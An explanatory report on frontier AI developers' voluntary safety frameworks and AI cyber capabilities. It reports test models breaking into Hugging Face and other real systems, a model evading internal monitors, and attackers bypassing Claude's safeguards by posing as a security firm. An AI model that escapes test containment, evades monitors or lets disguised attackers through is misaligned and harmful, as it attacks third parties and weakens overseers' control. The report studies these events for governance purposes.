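# Voluntary self-regulation by frontier AI developers and its limits as cyber capabilities grow

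## How frontier developers write and apply their own safety rules

Self-regulation means that companies write their own rules and check their own compliance. Much of the governance of advanced artificial intelligence works this way. Frontier developers are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They decide how to test a new model for dangerous abilities, which protections to add and when to release it. The law now requires a little of this. The rest consists of voluntary safeguards, which are tests, access limits and other protections that no law requires and that the developer can change.

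The growing cyber capabilities of AI models have put voluntary self-regulation under strain. Since April 2026 the strongest models have been able to find and exploit unknown software flaws with little or no human direction. In July OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, and by August OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Observers are debating the same small set of company documents, and they disagree about whether voluntary safeguards are still enough. Some want to keep them, some would legally require disclosure and outside audits, and others want governments to test the models and be able to stop a release.

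### Where the rules came from

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would have internal and external experts attack their models before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly what the models could and could not do. The promise did not specify how bad a test result had to be before a company should stop. Anthropic addressed this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI did so in its first Preparedness Framework in December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which made such documents the norm. Each company agreed to publish a framework, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without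 adequate protection, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The 2023 and 2024 commitments are not legally binding, and neither is the White House accord that six US companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

### The cycle, with OpenAI's cyber rules as the example

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on severe risks, covering the capabilities it tests for and the safeguards they require. Its central element is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a common pattern in which the developer identifies the main risks, sets thresholds, assesses each model against them, and adds safeguards when a model reaches one.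 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because its cyber thresholds are fairly concrete and OpenAI has since built a model that crosses the higher one.

OpenAI tracks a capability if there is a plausible path from it to severe harm, if OpenAI can measure it, and if the harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy. "Severe" here means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A ransomware attack that closed one hospital for a week would fall far below that threshold, and OpenAI leaves harms of that size to its other policies. The tracked areas are cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research.

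For each tracked capability OpenAI then sets two thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model is High when it removes the bottlenecks that now keep attackers from scaling up. It might do so by running an attack from beginning to end against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for flaws of practical use to an attacker and the work of exploiting them. Such a model makes existing kinds of attack more common. Critical is meant for threats without precedent, and a model can reach it in either of two ways:

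- Equipped with tools and working without human intervention, it can find zero-days (security flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Words such as "reasonably", "many" and "hardened" leave plenty of room for judgment. The problem is general. Several members of the Frontier Model Forum define thresholds by a model's ability to defeat good security practice, but the Forum concedes that its members have reached only limited agreement on what good practice is.

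OpenAI then runs a set of automated tests. For each test, the company decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best software tools they have, to find out what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out. If the automated scores leave doubt, the company can order slower work, such as probing by human experts or a study by an outside evaluator (an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or investigates an incident).

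Cybersecurity tests often take one of two forms. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, testers see whether the model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network. Scores on the simpler capture-the-flag exercises can rise quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 76% in November. By December, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity.

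Neither kind of test is conclusive. A model may have been trained on published solutions, which inflates its score, while a cyber range typically has no defenders, which makes attacks easier than they would be in the real world. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that developers weigh several sources of evidence together, but it admits that nobody yet knows which combination would be enough, so the decision still depends on someone's judgment.

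If OpenAI decides that a model has reached High, it must protect the model against theft. It must also have safeguards against misuse in place before giving outsiders access. These can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do with it, and limiting the model or its strongest abilities to approved users. Running the model inside the company for research or testing brings a different danger, which is that the model itself may do something nobody asked for. OpenAI requires safeguards against that before large-scale internal use.

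If a model reaches the Critical level, safeguards must also cover its development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's April 2025 rule was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no Critical model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An appendix gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, which OpenAI asks readers not to treat as a definitive checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's commentary on the 2025 text, finds the directions for preventing misuse fine but the required level of assurance "very unclear". The criticism is largely fair. The framework tells readers what kinds of protection to expect, but they could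 not use it to work out from a model's test results whether OpenAI would release that model.

At OpenAI, only employees and board members decide whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, receives one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or ask for different conditions and stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. The advisory group may seek an independent opinion, and OpenAI has committed to bringing in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them and when they are "available and feasible".

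The cycle ends with a system card, a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to report what it tested, what it found and which safeguards it added. System cards can include findings unfavourable to the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the first model that the company placed at Critical, discloses that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra evaded the company's internal monitors in some tests where researchers instructed it to. But a system card is still the developer's account of its own work. OpenAI may redact or summarise results to protect its intellectual property or for safety, and when a misconfigured test produced wrong values for Astra on a health benchmark, OpenAI took nineteen days to correct them.

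### Where other developers draw the line

Other developers appear to follow a similar cycle but with different thresholds. The table compares OpenAI's thresholds with those in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For Meta and Amazon, it gives the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026.

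| Developer | Cyber threshold | What follows when a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks | Protection against theft; misuse safeguards before release; safeguards against the model's own actions before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a broad goal | Safeguards during development; a halt to development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for them |
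| Google DeepMind | "Cyber uplift level 1": helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Stronger protection of model weights; release only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk on the basis of a written safety case |
| Anthropic | None among the four capability thresholds in version 3.4 | No cyber-specific trigger; general risk reports every three to six months |
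| Meta | Automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network, or automated exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | Depending on how far the model enables the outcome, no release or a stop to development |
| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | No release without appropriate safeguards |

The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members have converged on two concerns: that a model could let people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and that a model could carry out a whole attack alone. Nearly all of them treat the discovery of zero-days as a major marker of dangerous capability. They say much less about how a model would add to the abilities of a skilled, well-funded state hacking group, though such a group might do the most damage with it.

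The differences between the developers' rules matter more for what happened in July 2026. Google requires safeguards against cyber misuse only when it gives outsiders access to a model. For internal use and further development, it relies on protecting the weights and on background checks and access restrictions for its own staff. Google's separate threshold for models able to evade basic oversight does cover risky internal use, but its cyber threshold alone would not require any check on what a model does to other people's computers during a test. Both of OpenAI's thresholds apply inside the company.

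Anthropic is known for its warnings about cyberattacks, but its safety policy in force since July sets no threshold for cyber capabilities. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still listed a "Cyber Operations" threshold for Anthropic, covering models that greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. The current policy sets thresholds for two grades of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. Anthropic reserves the policy for the gravest dangers, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with other concerns elsewhere, for instance in its usage policy. It may well test carefully for cyber capabilities, but the policy does not commit it to any particular action when it finds them.

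### What "voluntary" means in practice

Each of these companies writes its own safety rules, runs the tests, interprets the results and can amend the rules. Anthropic calls its policy "our voluntary framework". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with a model. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between February and July 2026.

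Developers have been open about these changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, notes that the company "has always had the ability to revise" the policy, but acknowledges that outsiders could easily have thought its commitments were firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready in time. Google likewise expects its framework to "evolve substantially". OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing one.

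A framework's requirements can also loosen without changes to its text. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google also considers models already available from other developers when it judges how much harm a release would add. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and the Trust when such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to proceed.

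Developers have a good reason to keep their rules flexible. Anthropic argues that nobody can currently specify in detail which tests will reveal a dangerous model or which protections will suffice, and a company that wrote precise rules in 2023 would have spent the years since enforcing some bad ones. But when a developer changes a rule, outsiders struggle to tell whether it learned something or merely found the old rule inconvenient, because the company holds most of the evidence.

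The law has begun to regulate these frameworks in limited ways. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that what would count as a violation remains unclear. Signatories to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI addresses both sets of requirements in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document's top two cyber tiers closely track High and Critical, but it covers much smaller disasters, starting from a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI still writes the tiers and decides which one a model belongs in.

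### How much the frameworks commit anyone to

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted twelve companies that had published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It concluded that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make parts of it a legal requirement.

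In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyses risks, what it does about them and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

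The companies lost many points for vagueness. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and many said only that they "may consider" their most important actions, such as pausing development, or would take them where "appropriate". Most also scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified dangers. The study concludes that an outsider can hardly use such texts to predict what a company will do or to establish afterwards whether it kept its word.

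These percentages need careful interpretation because Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company with good safety practices but a thin framework scores badly. They checked whether each commitment was present but did not grade its quality, and they used criteria from earlier work by one of their co-authors. They also measured a field a few years old against industries that learned from decades of accidents, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the framework versions scored in the study.

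Most of these objections do not apply to a second figure in the study. A company that adopted the best existing practice among its peers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices combined would earn 75% and the median company earns 20%. For risk analysis the figures are 39% and 17%, but companies can argue that the methods for it do not exist yet. That argument does not apply to internal auditors, whom other industries have employed for generations, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving one.

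## What AI systems can now do in a cyberattack

The cyber thresholds in safety frameworks all refer to some form of offensive cyber capability, which is the ability to find security flaws, exploit them and carry an attack through a network. A model can be strong at one of these and weak at another, so a high score for finding flaws does not show that it could bring down a hospital's computers.

### The stages of an attack and the tests for each

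An attacker usually begins by surveying the target and looking for a flaw, such as a programming mistake or a badly configured server. The attacker then exploits the flaw, using it to make the system do something its owner never intended. Often this gives control of only one unimportant machine, so the attacker must then gain wider privileges, move from machine to machine and reach whatever is worth stealing or damaging. Booz Allen, a US consultancy that scores AI models on these skills, counts seven stages from the first survey to the final objective.

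Booz Allen scores finding flaws separately from the rest of an attack. In the easier discovery test, the model searches a small part of a program for flaws the testers planted, and in the harder one it searches a large part for previously unknown flaws. Another test measures how many stages of an attack the model completes in a live network, with and without starting login details. The testers rely on recorded network activity, not on the model's own account.

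Capture-the-flag exercises, which test single skills, are becoming too easy for the strongest models. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models but has no power to regulate them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise suggests that these exercises may be close to saturation, where strong models all score too well for the test to separate them.

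A real attack is also much harder to complete than a set of puzzles, because the steps depend on each other. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets one try at each, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish the whole attack only about 3% of the time (0.9 to the power of 32). To finish 30% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time. Real models can retry and work around obstacles, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide, but it explains why evaluators put more weight on cyber ranges, where the model has to complete all the steps in sequence.

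### AISI's first two ranges

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first survey to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

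The test conditions favoured the model. AISI instructed it to attack and gave it access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often use, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally trigger security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks. It drew no conclusion about whether the model could do the same to a well-defended company.

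A month later AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The two ranges were the same as before, with no defenders and with initial access already provided. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between three successes and six, but no model had solved Cooling Tower before. The newer version of Mythos Preview had the same name as the old one, and AISI pointed out that a notable jump in ability does not always need a new release. This is a problem for any oversight system that tests a model once and then treats the result as settled.

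### How fast the capability is growing

AISI also tracks progress by measuring each model's time horizon. It gives models self-contained tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness, and it rates each task by how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

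AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means growth of a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. When AISI published these figures in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it could not yet tell whether the two models marked a faster trend or an isolated jump.

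Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. Mythos Preview came out seven months later, in April 2026, and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is rough, since six tasks are few and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its day, but it suggests why AISI did not offer a new doubling time.

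The February estimate seems fairly robust, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, but the tasks have become too easy. AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. Without this cap, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes progress up to early 2026 under a limit that a determined attacker would not follow, and AISI says the curve is not a forecast.

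### Zero Energy

By the end of the year AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI did not plant a weak path for models to find, as it had in earlier ranges. It spent five months on the project and expected that models would not be able to complete the range for a long time.

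Two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

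AISI gave the models only the objective of taking administrative control of the research part of the network. The models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. Inventing new attacks from a broad goal is one of the marks of OpenAI's Critical threshold, and AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to place both models at that level.

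AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits: one Windows protection was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the most recent security updates, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

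The setup error weakens the evidence about the first stage of an attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login details but effectively started like an intruder who already had a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a fairly well-protected network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

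The lack of defenders is a larger gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, gives separate scores for different skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. On avoiding detection, it scored 52% to the older model's 51%, even though Zero Energy had separated the two models completely. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on what it called fully hardened targets. That may not contradict AISI's findings, since the two evaluators could easily mean different things by "hardened", but it is a reason not to assume that a model able to beat Zero Energy could breach a bank with a competent security team.

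However, a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guiding it could all improve on AISI's results, which the institute regards as a minimum. Attackers also do not always start from nothing. In RAND's experiments, one AI model used the progress that a different model had already made in the same system, which saved time and money.

### What attackers have done with AI agents

The best-documented case predates all these results. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got round Claude's safeguards partly by posing as a security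 firm doing defensive tests. Claude's output was sometimes wrong, listing stolen login details that did not work or presenting public information as secret.

These figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders lack the records to check them. Even so, the campaign shows that an agent could do most of the labour in a real intrusion well before any model could finish The Last Ones. Skilled people who choose the targets and check the output can make up for a lot of the agent's unreliability.

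A year later such tools had spread. The NCSC said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers use software, built for authorised security testing, that lets an AI model run hacking tools by itself. They combine it with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or with model access bought from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Martin gives no figure for how much of this activity ran without human involvement.

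None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The tools are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now. But they work fast, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run in large numbers, so an unprotected system that might once have gone unnoticed for years becomes a likely victim.

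AI's total effect on cyberattacks is still unclear. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported record rates of software patching but no comparable rise in cyberattacks. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that NCSC officials were warning in early November of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, although experts had still not observed a matching increase in exploitation. The marked rise found later was in attacks that used AI, some of which would presumably have happened anyway by older means. The misuse documented so far involves known weaknesses and cheap models, and it falls well short of what the Astra models did in AISI's tests. It is hard to tell from these reports whether that is because restricted release works or because attackers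 take time to adopt new tools.

### What makes cyber capability hard to regulate

Finding a flaw is the same task whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration errors, and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month, and major technology companies now fix hundreds in one update. A rule that stopped models from finding flaws would also stop defenders from using them this way, so developers have instead tried to distinguish between users. OpenAI, for instance, offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals only to approved security professionals. Such distinctions can fail, as they did in 2025 when attackers posed as a security firm.

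Attackers and defenders would not benefit equally from access to the same AI systems. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because AI systems that defend a network autonomously are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can also fail many times and keep trying, while a defender who lets an agent change a working network may cause the outage the agent was supposed to prevent. A flaw remains dangerous until every affected organisation has installed the fix.

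Cyber skill also grows along with general programming ability. Using results from the research non-profit METR, AISI calculates that time horizons for software engineering have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The skills overlap so much that a common cause is likely, though similar growth rates do not prove one. gentic.news, reporting on AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5, likewise says that the institute warned of cyber capabilities emerging from general gains in AI. The Astra models are general-purpose products, not specialised hacking systems. A developer that improves a model's programming will probably also make it better at cyberattacks, so a regulator cannot deal with the problem by licensing only a small class of "cyber models".

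Testing is itself risky because evaluators tell a model to break in while its safeguards are off. If the test environment is not fully isolated, the model can attack a real organisation. OpenAI's models did this to Hugging Face in July (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic means. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet. A law that applied only when a company released a model would not cover the period when the model's safeguards are most likely to be off.

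## The case for keeping safeguards voluntary

AI and cyberattacks keep changing, and people who want to keep safeguards voluntary see that as a reason not to write a law yet. The Trump White House has based US policy on this view, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends much of it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas would go further. His SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules that hinder them.

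The companies' views are less uniform. The six that signed the White House accord in September 2026 expressed the voluntary view when they declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Yet Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, described OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft raising alarms about safety that same month, while the warnings that regulation could stifle innovation came from critics.

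### Knowledge and speed

A developer has a model's training data, every intermediate version, the version that rarely refuses and records of how people use the model, while an outside tester typically sees one version for a limited time. Trump made this point after the accord, telling reporters that it is "very hard" for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. AISI's experience with the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview gives this some support because anyone who had tested only the first would have underrated the model.

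Researchers can test whether developers know best by comparing what a developer reported about a model with what outside evaluators later found. The White House's own actions count against the strongest version of the claim, that developers know everything worth knowing about cyberattacks. In June it told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to help build secret tests of models' hacking ability, which would have little point if that version were true. A company can understand its model very well and still know less than the NSA about how a state attacks a power grid.

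Developers can also act quickly, as Anthropic did when it issued five versions of its policy in about five months. Congress moves far more slowly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the accord that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House task force, and that consensus had been "elusive". A company can change a rule in days, but whether its changes respond to the danger needs testing. Because a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one, an observer can check both how soon the rule changed after the company learned of a problem and whether the change made it stricter.

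An early law might also lock in the wrong tests. Suppose Congress had required special safeguards at the start of 2025 for any model that could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag exercise. No model could do it then, but the law would now cover a great many models, and a regulator could not tell from the test which of them could get through a defended network.

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 became outdated in a similar way. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the commitments that mention particular models to those more powerful overall than the frontier at the time, with examples including GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. That threshold now exempts very little. This did no great harm because the commitments were not binding, but if the same wording had been in a statute, Congress would have had to amend it. This is a good argument against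 laws that name particular tests, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to publish the results of whatever tests they run or to admit auditors, because neither requirement depends on knowing the right test in advance.

### Reputation, customers and the courts

Supporters of the voluntary approach think developers still answer to customers, who can leave; investors, who can withhold money; and people harmed by a model, who can sue. There are signs of such pressure. On the day of the accord, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus, the document a company prepares for investors before a listing, that its technology could pose catastrophic risks.

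But Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, about two months after its models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI may not raise the money on those terms, but it evidently did not expect investors to treat the incident as disqualifying. A proper test of the premise would compare sales, valuations and insurance terms before and after an incident, ideally for several companies.

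Liability is an awkward support for a voluntary regime because it depends on law. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs rely on California's computer-fraud statute. They also cite the state's frontier AI law to argue that the model acting autonomously is not a sufficient defence. Anthropic told investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws would apply to harms from its chatbots. Nobody will know what a developer would have to pay until courts rule on some of these cases, and a penalty of unknown size several years away probably does little to slow a release planned for next week.

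Kevin Frazier, who writes for Cato, argues in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (2026) that new rules should be tailored to clear market failures, or to cases where a lack of regulatory certainty prevents important development of the technology. (FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under a federal regulator's supervision, and some people want a version of it for AI.) This condition is sensible, but the events of July may well meet it. When a model under test breaks into a third party's computers, some of the harm falls on people who had no say in running the test. Economists call such harm an externality, a textbook example of market failure.

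### Defenders, China and the power of the state

Rules that hold back dangerous models also hold back useful ones. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, the White House says the administration aims to deploy "the best and safest tech" rapidly against any threat. It wants AI security tools to reach rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which can rarely afford a strong security team. Companies have sometimes put defenders first without being required to. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview.

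Competition with China adds to the argument against delay. When Trump launched his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he called it "a national security imperative" for the United States to keep "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*. On this argument, if American developers wait for permission and Chinese developers do not, the United States will lose its lead and the dangerous capability will still be developed.

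Both arguments depend on a compulsory check taking long enough to matter. At AISI's February 2026 rate, the length of cyber task that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows by roughly 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. A three-month wait is therefore serious, but a one-month wait is fairly modest. Even these figures exaggerate the loss to the American lead, because a developer can train its next model while waiting for approval to release the current one. Defenders do lose the whole waiting period, unless the rule gives them early access.

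Cato's writers also worry about government power. Londono (2026), *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the state's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. An official who can block a model for being dangerous could perhaps block it for giving answers the president dislikes. Huddleston (2026), *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, adds that society has found better ways to balance the risks of new technology than shutting down innovation. Evidence can show how governments have used comparable powers, but it cannot settle how much danger from AI a society should accept to keep such a power out of officials' hands, or who should bear the burden of proof when nobody is sure. The case for voluntary safeguards and the views that oppose it both rest on value judgements about those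 questions.

### The June order and the August tests

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that applied the voluntary approach to cyber capabilities. The administration had reportedly debated it for months, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the draft that the White House postponed in late May nearly identical to the final text. But the time for government review fell from 90 days in an unsigned draft to 30, according to *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, from the privacy professionals' association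 IAPP.

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to carry out two tasks. They had to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer can:

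- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose those partners, who would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The access comes with protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and according to the fact sheet, companies may measure their own models against the classified benchmark. The order has no provision for telling the public what the tests found.

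A developer may refuse any of this. Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still impose such a requirement by law. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company that gave access for only two days would comply. The period ends when the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. Morrison Foerster's description of access "for 30 days before deployment" is therefore slightly too strong on both points. If the NSA found something alarming during that period, it could warn the developer, but the order gives it no new power to delay the release.

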